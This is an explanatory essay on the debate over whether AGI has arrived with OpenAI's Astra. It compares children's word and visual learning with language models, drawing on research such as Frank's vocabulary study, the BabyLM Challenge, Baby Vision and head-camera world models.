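Self-driving cars are a more successful case of AI in the physical world. Waymo publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with human drivers', and the AGI Society lists these comparisons among the established measures of AI outside text. But these cars rely on systems built for driving, so they show that machines can do one more human job without adding to what Astra or Claude can do.

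### Tests that nobody has run

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society published a comparison of the model's results with tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step office tasks. The Society also cited Astra's scores on the ARC games.

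There was no result from Astra itself for some tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, for which the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The Society also lists the Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Society concluded that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had never been directly evaluated on Astra.

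A missing result is different from a failure. Astra often fails at the long office tasks in AutomationBench. If nobody has tested whether it can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, it has neither passed nor failed that task, although its robot score is a good reason to expect failure. A lack of failures isn't enough to show that AGI has arrived, but people who say it hasn't should be able to cite a measured failure.

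The ten tasks of Marcus and Miles Brundage illustrate the difference. They listed them for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven are things that a capable person might learn to do:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer searching questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
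- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

Three days after Astra's release, Marcus estimated that it might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. His estimate was not based on a trial. Astra has helped to convert a major proof into checkable form, and the ARC games are a simple version of the video-game task, so his estimate is defensible but may be low. The standard of eight out of ten is a bigger problem, because someone who could do all seven ordinary tasks would still have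 to write a prize-winning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery to meet it.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a test that would be harder to prepare for, because a judge would design an exercise and keep it secret until the test begins. The judge could also give the exercise to a person, which would provide the human comparison that many benchmarks lack.

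### Uneven, unreliable and dependent

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, describes current systems as "jagged AGI", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Defenders of the claim that general AI has arrived argue that people's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to cook, and a blind mathematician can't describe a photograph, but nobody would say either lacks general intelligence.

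This is a good answer to anyone who requires an AGI to be good at everything. But people's weaknesses are easier to anticipate than a model's. An employer can assume that a sighted person who proves theorems can also count the chairs in a picture. It is harder to predict one of a model's abilities from another. That makes it hard to infer general competence from a few impressive results, though it doesn't prove that the competence is missing.

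A related objection, quoted in the Entrepreneur article, is that AGI will be here only when people can trust the output without checking it. Few people would meet that standard, since publishers employ editors and companies employ auditors to check people's work. Chen and his colleagues respond similarly to the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, by noting that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently.

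A commenter at Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions they are unsure about, while a model's errors are unpredictable. On a related fault, OpenAI reports that Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor to misstate its own capabilities in one test. But undetected errors still add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices a mistake will complete a twenty-step task correctly only 54% of the time. People make mistakes at individual steps too, so the gap between people and models depends largely on how well each notices and repairs errors.

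Current models also learn little that lasts after their training ends. Chen and his colleagues discuss a related complaint, that models need far more data than children do, and treat it as a matter of efficiency. They compare two chess masters and argue that one who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This is a fair defence of the skills a model already has, but it doesn't address the model's inability to master a new job.

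The last objection is that models depend on people to give them goals. In the *Nature* article, Chen and his colleagues accept that models don't set independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, considers it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals when the situation changes and pursuing them flexibly, and he thinks Chen and his colleagues needed much more argument to reject that idea.

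Only some kinds of help count against an agent. Most employees get their goals from a manager and use tools that other people made, so an agent's competence shouldn't be doubted for doing the same. But if a supervisor has to step in whenever the work goes wrong, some of the competence is the supervisor's. A useful test would be to give a person and an agent the same tools and instructions, and count how often a supervisor has to step in for each.

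### The definition behind each verdict

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often using different standards.

| Who | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Arrived by 2023 | Can attempt almost any information task that words can describe, including new ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Arrived by February 2026 | Does almost all human cognitive tasks, without needing a body or its own goals |
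| Brockman and Huang | Arrived with Astra, if not earlier | None stated |
| Walsh | Probably not arrived | Matches all human cognitive abilities |
| Marcus | Not arrived | Flexible in the real world; eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence |

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a more modest claim that AGI has arrived. The research firm expects AGI to develop in stages and says the first has begun, in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. This definition makes AGI much easier to reach, but it drops most of what the word "general" was meant to add.

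The other positive and negative verdicts are more compatible than they look. A system can attempt almost any task someone can describe, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require, and still lack some ability that an eight-year-old has. The case that AI has reached roughly human breadth is now strong for work done through a computer. Few people could match a leading model across mathematics, programming, forecasting and dozens of languages, and when it fails on paid projects, it mostly fails to match specialists. The case is much weaker if the standard includes everything an ordinary adult can do, such as loading a washing machine, continuing to learn a job for years and reliably understanding a simple picture.

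OpenAI's charter sets another standard, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides into broad ability across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without constant direction. Astra is more autonomous than earlier models, but the charter also requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. An agent that matches the professional on 41.3% of freelance projects, all suitable for remote work, has not met that requirement.

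## How children learn words from so little

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that described the imitation game, Turing (1950) also suggested building an intelligent machine by programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be fairly easy to write. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

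Developers of language models follow half of this plan. A new network is close to a blank notebook, since its weights are arbitrary and nobody writes knowledge into it. But its education is very different from a child's. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of which adults wrote for other adults, and it does this without a teacher, body or conversation partner. It also takes in far more language than any child hears. Joscha Bach objected to this when he said that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need the entire internet.

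### The gap in data

By the age of three, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). The average is lower. Recordings of 42 children give about 1,537 words an hour, or about 20 million words in three years if a child is awake for 12 hours a day. By thirteen, the total may be about 100 million. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares this with Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 after training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words).

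Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times the 100 million words a thirteen-year-old has heard. The ratio in words is smaller because many words take more than one token. In the transcripts that Frank used, 24 million words made about 47 million tokens, or nearly two tokens per word. At that rate, Llama 3 was trained on about 75,000 times as many words as the thirteen-year-old has heard, and a child would need about a million years to hear that many. These figures put the gap at nearly five orders of magnitude, larger than the three to four (a factor of 1,000 to 10,000) that researchers often cite.

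The ratio counts only language, but a child who hears "cup" can often also see one, pick it up and hand it to someone who answers. Some of Llama 3's extra text taught it about law, chemistry and programming, which few thirteen-year-olds know much about. A count of the words in a collection also leaves out repetition, because developers can run the same text through a network many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. It would be fairer to give a model about as much language as a child gets and then measure what it has learned.

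### Why later words come faster

Frank made this comparison for early vocabulary. His data cover 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, in three groups learning American English, one learning Norwegian and one learning Japanese. Parents filled in a standard checklist at least three times, marking the words their child said.

Psychologists often picture word learning as filling buckets. Each word has its own bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and once the bucket is full the child knows the word. Frank wanted to find out whether the drops stay the same size as the child grows. In his model, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability, θ (theta), and the word's difficulty, δ (delta):

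chance = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Ability grows with age:

θ = ξ + κ × log(t ÷ 18) + log H

- t is the child's age in months, and 18 months is just a reference point.
- ξ (xi) is how efficiently the child learns at the reference age.
- κ (kappa) is how steeply ability rises with age.
- H is a constant, the number of waking hours in a month.

The odds of saying a word are the chance that the child says it divided by the chance that the child doesn't. In this model they are proportional to age raised to the power κ, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If κ is 1, each month of age adds the same amount to the odds. If κ is greater than 1, each month adds more than the month before.

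Suppose a 15-month-old has a 1% chance of saying "spoon", which is odds of 1 to 99. With a κ of 1, the odds double to 2 to 99 by 30 months, a chance of about 2%. With a κ of 12, the odds grow by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, to about 41 to 1, a chance of about 98%.

Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and his model placed 99.5% of children above 1. When he forced κ to be 1, the model predicted that children would learn the checklist words between the ages of 5 months and 21 years, although the children in the study were already saying such words before they turned three. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Recordings from four other studies show that the number of words children hear per hour hardly changes with age, so older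 children aren't simply hearing more.

For comparison with children, Frank trained GPT-2, a small model of a 2019 design, on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how well it predicted 609 common early words. The values of κ clustered around 1, which means that learning did not accelerate. Because this measurement covered repeated passes over the same text, he also trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words. Their learning did not accelerate either. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the avoidable prediction error, however much text the model had already read.

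Frank points out that his result comes from a statistical model, not an experiment, so it describes children's acceleration without identifying its cause. Parents report what a child says, so some of the rise may come from children becoming more talkative or better at pronouncing words. Most families also filled in too few checklists to give a reliable κ for their child.

Children and networks are also hard to compare because a child says a word, while a network assigns it a probability. Frank fitted the same type of curve to both, and children's κ remained far higher, but using the same curve doesn't make the two measures equivalent. The study is good evidence that children's word learning accelerates and that a conventional network's doesn't. It is weaker evidence about the size of the difference, and it doesn't show that every possible network would behave like GPT-2.

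### What a hundred million words can teach a model

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, covers more of language than vocabulary. Under the rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), teams train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. They may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection of speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Models may go through the text about ten times. The organisers added this limit because hundreds of repetitions would be implausible for a child and would favour teams with more computers.

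In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) describe an entry in the 100-million-word track that ranked sixth of 55 when they wrote. Its results are uneven, as is typical.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 50% | 79.5% |
| EWoK | Judge which statement fits a situation | 50% | 59.5% |
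| COMPS | Work out that a new kind of thing shares the properties of its category | 50% | 59.2% |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose a sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Entity tracking | Identify what is in a box after objects have moved | 20% | 20.9% |

The model does well on grammar, such as preferring "the keys are on the table" to "the keys is on the table". Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries matched a far larger Llama model on this test, but trailed people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. The highest score in the track on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, was 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model did no better than chance on physical common sense and on keeping track of objects.

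Some entries score higher at tracking objects, but *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with those scores. The scoring method favours some answers for their length and how common their words are, so untrained models of a type that fills in missing words got about 42% on the test, above the rate expected from random guessing.

The 10-million-word track shows a similar pattern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries in September 2026, including the top one, which their own automated research system had developed. The entries scored 67% to 73% on grammar and 36% to 41% on physical common sense, where their scores were close to chance.

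Most of the BabyLM text is not speech to children, so the competition is weak evidence of what a model could learn from one family's conversation. For *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts of videos recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking homes. GPT-2 models trained on a single family's speech chose the grammatical sentence 55% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on all 20 families' speech reached 67%, but its judgements of similarity in word meaning had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's, and its score for world knowledge stayed at 50%, the guessing rate.

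The transcripts contain about 2.8 million tokens in total, only a few months' worth of what one child hears, so low scores are unsurprising. Still, as the data grew, scores for grammar rose much faster than scores for meaning, and scores for world knowledge didn't rise at all. Feng and colleagues got better results on meaning and world knowledge from dialogues GPT-4 made up. One possible reason is that a parent and child can both see that the milk has spilled, so neither has to say it, while an invented dialogue has to describe the scene.

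*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing speech from more children, without increasing the total amount of speech, improved models' predictions of new speech more clearly than it improved their grammar. Together, these experiments suggest that a model can learn much of grammar from as much language as a child gets, but that with current training methods it learns too little about what words mean and how the world works.

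### Where children's advantage comes from

Part of the answer may be that children's brains mature. During the first three years, memory improves and children recognise spoken words faster, which lets them learn more from each sentence. A network's design, by contrast, usually stays the same throughout training. Maturation could produce a high κ even if experience never made children better at learning. Frank's data can't separate the effects of maturation and experience, because children grow older and gain experience at the same time.

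Children also learn how to learn words. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside an unfamiliar object can guess that "whisk" means the unfamiliar one, and grammar gives clues to the meaning of a new verb. Learning such strategies would explain why children need fewer examples for later words. However, Frank describes an earlier computer model by Mitchell and McMurray in which every known word made later ones easier to learn. That help changed the timing of vocabulary growth but couldn't by itself make it speed up. Children probably have to acquire better strategies as well as more words.

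Many early words also name things a child already understands. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) argues that adding a word to a familiar concept takes little new learning. A toddler who has handled cups only has to attach a name to them, whereas a network that learns from text alone has to work out what a cup is from other words. This fits the BabyLM results, since grammar depends less on knowing about objects than physical common sense does. A machine might get the same head start from video or from having a body.

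Children also have parents who answer them, name what they are looking at and notice misunderstandings. Feng and colleagues found that the best training data had features of good conversation, as well as varied words. But attempts to add interaction to BabyLM have been disappointing. Teams could have a larger model correct or score the small model's writing, and none of the models submitted to that track beat the best text-only models. Adding pictures didn't help either. Few teams tried these methods, though, and a language model that scores stories is a poor substitute for a parent in the same room, so the results don't show that interaction is unimportant for children.

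Some linguists have argued that children hear too little to learn grammar unless much of it is inborn. BabyLM weakens that argument because networks with no built-in grammar learn most of the distinctions in BLiMP. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM competition that a human amount of data can support sound grammatical generalisations, but added that models don't yet learn them as a child plausibly would.

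Children may be born with something more general than grammar. In an experiment by Gary Marcus and others, seven-month-olds heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA or ABB and then recognised the pattern in syllables they had never heard. Brasoveanu and colleagues, who cite this experiment, gave their own network a separate mechanism for relations between words. After 10 million words of training, the best version scored about 2.5 percentage points higher on grammar than the best comparable network without the mechanism. The right built-in structure helps, but this mechanism closes only a small part of the gap between networks and children.

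### Evolution and the one-example reply

Defenders of language models can reply that the comparison is unfair because a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, while a new network starts with arbitrary weights, so pre-training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and experience. Turing similarly likened the structure of the child machine to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection in 1950.

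This reply is partly right. In Chollet's formula for intelligence, whatever a baby inherits counts as prior knowledge, and ignoring it makes the baby seem a more efficient learner than it is. But children can't have inherited their words, because a baby of any ancestry learns whatever language the people around it speak. They can't have inherited a large store of facts either, because the human genome, with about three billion letters of four kinds, can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up more than a thousand times as much space. So babies are more likely to have inherited a good way of learning than a body of knowledge. Evolution may explain why children need so little data, but engineers would still have to find a method that works as well.

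Another reply is that a model that learns slowly during pre-training can still learn quickly afterwards. Given a made-up word and one example of its use in the prompt, a current model can usually use the word correctly, much as the preschooler does with "ibex". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on this ability when they asked models for "equiantonyms".

But a model needs a great deal of data before it can learn a word this way. Charpentier and colleagues found that reliable learning from examples in a prompt does not emerge in models of BabyLM size. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanism developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times as much language as a thirteen-year-old has heard. The model also loses the new word when the conversation ends, unless the software around it saves the word, whereas the preschooler may remember the ibex for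 life.

Research cited by Frank suggests that models can become fast word learners by practising learning new words from a few examples, so ordinary pre-training may not be the only way to get this ability. If that practice also worked with only as much language as a child gets, and the model kept what it learned, the change should show up as a κ well above 1 under Frank's method.

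## Learning by seeing, acting and growing up

Babies learn about objects long before they can name them. In their first months, they can follow a moving toy, tell shapes apart and judge which things are nearer. During the first year, they also learn to expect an unsupported object to fall and a ball at rest to stay still until something hits it.

Psychologists can't ask babies what they expect, so they measure how long babies look. A baby soon tires of a repeated event and looks longer at a surprising one. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as if the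 box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. They did not show this preference when the box stood beside the screen, out of its path.

The natural explanation is that the babies knew the hidden box was still there and expected it to block the screen. Psychologists still argue about this experiment because later experimenters found that babies sometimes prefer the full swing even without a box. But studies with other objects and events also suggest that babies know hidden objects are still there.

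Some of this early learning comes from watching and listening. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the example of six-month-olds, who can tell one monkey's face from another's but lose this ability by nine months as they specialise in human faces. Other skills come from trying things out. Babies roll and crawl before they walk, although the adults around them do neither, and even babies with hearing loss experiment with their voices.

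### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but has had little time to refine abstract reasoning. People underestimate how much work seeing takes because their brains do most of it without their noticing.

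Movement also involves far more choices than the 30 or so moves a chess player has. According to Dupoux and his colleagues, a robot's body can have 200 to 300 independent ways to move. If each of 200 had only two settings, the body could take about 10⁶⁰ positions. Engineers also have little data to work with, because the internet is full of text but contains few records of how hard a hand should grip a cup.

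The paradox describes what engineers have found so far and is not a law of nature. Recognising speech and photographs was very hard in 1988 and is now routine. But the pattern persists. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics, while leading language models still couldn't load a simulated washing machine.

### Visual puzzles for children

Testing whether a model can see is easier than testing whether it can move, because a vision test needs only pictures. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions that require little language or general knowledge. They chose the types of question using textbooks for children under 12 and standard vision tests. The questions involve spotting small differences, following lines, imagining solid shapes and continuing patterns. In one, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and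 an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test-taker has to say which item goes into which bin.

Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Gemini got the bins wrong because it switched lines where they crossed. Some questions asked how many blocks were in a partly hidden stack. The adults got all of these right, and no model got more than 20.5% of them.

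To compare the models with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 pupils aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 from a single school. Gemini scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports average scores of about 40% for the three-year-olds and 65% for the six-year-olds.

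Children who get most of the questions wrong clearly don't find such tasks effortless, though Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds do. Some of the puzzles are hard for adults too, who got only 77.8% right when they had to work out how a cube unfolds. So the test measures skills that children build up over many years, and we can learn little from it about what a baby knows.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the fine detail. A person can compare two outlines without describing either. If words were the whole problem, a model that answers by drawing should do much better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. These scores are not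 directly comparable with the others, but being able to draw is evidently not enough to solve the problems reliably.

Scores rose sharply once developers let models write and run Python programs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* gives results with and without Python, while the company's *Kimi K3*, published in July 2026, gives results only with it.

| | Without code | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – |
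| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | – |

With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, count the pixels of one colour, or trace a line from pixel to pixel, then check the result and try again. Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2.6 up to 50 steps per question. Claude Fable 5's 90.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Gemini's 49.7%. Python alone added almost 29 points to Kimi K2.6's score and between 4 and about 30 points to the scores of the four other models in the same comparison. Without scores for the newer models working unaided, it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from better vision. Developers could also have prepared for the test, because Chen and colleagues released the questions publicly, and some of Moonshot's researchers had helped create the test.

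The higher scores still matter because a system that can reliably solve a visual puzzle has that ability, whether it does so by looking or by writing a program. But writing programs is too slow for some practical tasks. For example, a robot could not write several programs to find the edge of a falling cup in time to catch it.

### A network that learns from a child's view

Models like Gemini learn from huge collections of pictures and text. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tried to find out how much a network could learn from what a child sees. Michael Frank, who had found that children's word learning accelerates, was part of the team. They used video from cameras that children wore on their heads, and trained the network as follows:

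1. A program picks two frames from a video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small squares, or patches.
2. The network receives the whole first frame but only a tenth of the patches from the second, chosen at random.
3. It predicts the whole second frame.
4. The program compares the prediction with the real frame, pixel by pixel, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error.

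Suppose the video shows a hand pushing a red cup across a table. The first frame contains the colours and shapes, and the few patches from the second frame show how some parts of the scene have moved. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network has to treat the cup as a single thing whose parts move together. Nobody labels the cup or tells the network that objects exist.

After training, the researchers can find out what the network has learned by making a small change to its input and comparing the two predictions:

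answer = aggregate(compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x′)))

- Ψ (psi) is the trained network.
- x is the original input, and x′ is the same input with a small change.
- "Compare" measures how the two predictions differ.
- "Aggregate" turns those differences into an answer.

To find the outline of the cup, for instance, they move one patch of it slightly to the side. The network then predicts a picture in which the rest of the cup has moved too but the table has not. Comparing this picture with the original shows how far each pixel moved, and the pixels that moved more than a set distance make up the cup.

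Answers to simple questions can help with harder ones. For example, once the network can track how points move between two pictures, it can judge distance from a pair of pictures taken side by side, like the views from a person's two eyes. Nearby objects shift more between the two views than distant ones. Aw and colleagues call the network a "world model" because it predicts the results of imagined changes, and "zero-shot" because it gets no practice examples of the tasks.

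The main version learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children between about five months and five years old. That is roughly three months of a child's waking life. Another version learned from 132 hours, or about two weeks of waking time, all recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

The main version was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. On video of real scenes, it tracked movement about as well as specialised systems that had learned from labelled examples. It rivalled some specialised systems at finding the outlines of objects, though it did slightly worse than the best one. In a test of simple physics, it scored close to 100% on most types of question, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves the thing underneath it. The version trained on one child's video did about as well as the main version on most tasks.

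Networks learned much less from the same videos when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead of showing the first one in full. So part of the gap between how much data children and machines need comes from the training method, and engineers can narrow it by improving that method.

However, the physics results are less impressive than the scores suggest. Aw and colleagues created the test themselves, and they counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was. They also showed the network where the hand would end up. The test didn't cover whether the network can represent that a hidden object still exists, which Baillargeon looked for in babies, because a network given only two frames has no record of what was there earlier. It didn't cover whether the network can represent that heavy things are harder to move either. Nobody has given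 children and the network the same tests, so the results don't show that it sees as well as a child of any particular age.

The network also had two kinds of help. Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures for querying it, which they compare to brain circuits that a baby might inherit. The children had chosen what to look at and pick up, so the network benefited from their exploration without exploring for itself.

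It can't name anything it sees, and linking sight to language seems to be harder. In July 2026, *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, described EgoBabyVLM, a test in which models that combine pictures and text work with about 1,000 hours of video from children's head cameras. The models did much worse with this messy footage than with the tidy collections developers normally use.

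### Watching, acting and switching between them

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik think a machine that only watches will always miss part of what a child learns. They divide learning into two kinds, which they call System A and System B. System A is learning from observation, as when a baby gets used to the sounds of its parents' language or a language model learns to predict the next word. System B is learning from action, as when a baby learns to walk or a program learns a video game by trial and error.

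Learning by observing and learning by acting make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A system that only observes can take in enormous amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. If a lamp always comes on when someone enters a room, it can't tell by watching whether the switch or the door controls the lamp. A system that learns by acting can find out by trying the switch, but it may need a vast number of attempts to learn something simple. It would need fewer if it had already learned a world model from observation, because it could try out actions in the model before taking them.

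Engineers have combined the two in games. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict how a game would develop and used those predictions to plan its moves. But people decided in advance when, how and from what it would learn. A toddler with a new toy makes these decisions herself. She may shake the toy, watch another child play with it, ask for help, or stop and think.

Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose a third part, System M, to control the other two. It would leave pictures and movements to them and monitor simple signals, such as how wrong the latest predictions were, how uncertain the machine is, or how much energy a robot has left. It would use these signals to decide which part should learn and from what. If predictions about a new toy kept failing, for example, System M could switch the machine from using the toy to exploring it. At other times it could disconnect the senses and muscles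 and let the machine learn from stored memories, as the brain replays recent events during sleep.

System M would follow fixed rules, as if evolution had supplied them. Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding good rules by imitating evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated machine learns over a whole lifetime. In the outer loop, a program scores that lifetime and adjusts the machine's starting design. Each lifetime yields only one score, so the search might need millions of them.

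Nobody has built this system, and Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint. They say machines able to learn on their own across a broad range of tasks are probably decades away. The resources needed for the search are a good reason to expect their proposal to take a long time, but we can't infer from this how soon someone might find a more efficient method.

### Learning after release

Dupoux and colleagues also object that AI models, "once deployed, learn essentially *nothing*". Because the weights stay frozen after release, engineers have to retrain a model if the world changes.

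Leaving the weights fixed is partly a precaution. When a network trains on new material, the changes can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and makes those harder to change. This protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones. A model that keeps learning is also harder to control, as Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge, because a company's safety tests apply to the model as it was when tested.

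The experiment with the children's videos is somewhat encouraging. Aw and colleagues trained one version of the network on a single child's recordings in order of age, and showed it each clip only once. They shuffled clips within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, but never across longer periods. This version did about as well as the one that saw the clips many times in random order, so it did not forget what it had learned from the early recordings. But a child's home looks much the same at nine months as at thirty months, so this is a much easier test of memory than learning French and then chemistry.

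Other researchers update a model while it is in use. In one method, called test-time training, a model attempts a problem, a checker picks out the promising attempts, and the model trains on them before it tries again. Researchers have tried related methods in speech recognition, in image models, and in robots that correct their movements as they work. Dupoux and colleagues describe all these methods as minor variations on a rigid system, and contrast them with children, who learn a whole language while already using their brains.

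The other approach leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model a longer record to work from. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for about a month of the speech a toddler hears. Software can also save notes from one session for the next. A fuller record can help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra reached its near-perfect score on the ARC games only when it could keep its own reasoning. But the model then depends on that record, and Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become very unstable if the harness does not return all the model's earlier reasoning.

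The charge is therefore a fair description of the weights in ordinary use, but it is too strong if it means that a system can't improve with experience. An agent that writes down how a company files its invoices will file the next one better. Skills that nobody can put into notes are a harder problem. A violinist who woke up tomorrow without her years of practice could not play by reading her own written advice. Acquiring this kind of tacit knowledge probably has to change the learner itself, and no method has yet let a model build it up over years without forgetting what it already knew.

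### Whether a machine needs a childhood

Some people conclude that general AI will have to learn as a child does. Hubert Dreyfus, for one, thought that a computer's lack of a childhood was part of what kept it from human intelligence. The argument has two premises:

1. Human general intelligence depends on learning by seeing, acting and growing up among other people.
2. No other way of learning can produce the same abilities.

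If both are true, a machine must learn in the same way to have those abilities.

The first premise is broadly right, but it is less clear which parts of childhood are essential. Children born blind learn to reason, and so do children who can never walk. They have other senses, and they can still affect the people and things around them. So no particular sense or way of moving is necessary, though some chance to act and get a response may be.

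The second premise is much weaker. Without a body or a childhood, language models have learned to write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, though they needed far more text than a child hears. Even on visual puzzles, models that write programs score close to adults by a method no child uses.

The usual comparison is with flight. People once tried to fly by copying birds, but aircraft get lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines, and they fly faster than any bird. By the same reasoning, engineers could reach general intelligence without copying how children develop it. Dupoux and colleagues accept something like this, since they want to take inspiration from natural intelligence without having to replicate it.

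By the same comparison, some features of childhood may still be necessary. Aircraft don't need to flap, but they do need lift, as birds do. Learning to crawl is probably like flapping, one of several solutions. Learning from the results of one's own actions may be more like lift, because a machine in a new situation has to find out what causes what, and the answer may not be written down anywhere. Aircraft also can't do everything birds do, such as land on a branch, and language models are still poor at the physical tasks that children learn by handling things.

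Whether a machine needs childlike learning to count as an AGI is a separate question from whether engineers need it to build one. If someone copied an adult's brain exactly and the copy woke up today, it would never have had a childhood, but it could speak, cook and learn a new job as well as the original. It would have general intelligence. A machine counts as an AGI because of the range of things it can do, so its history can't disqualify it. The ability to learn new skills does matter, because people have it and several definitions of AGI require it, but a machine could learn them in a way no child does.

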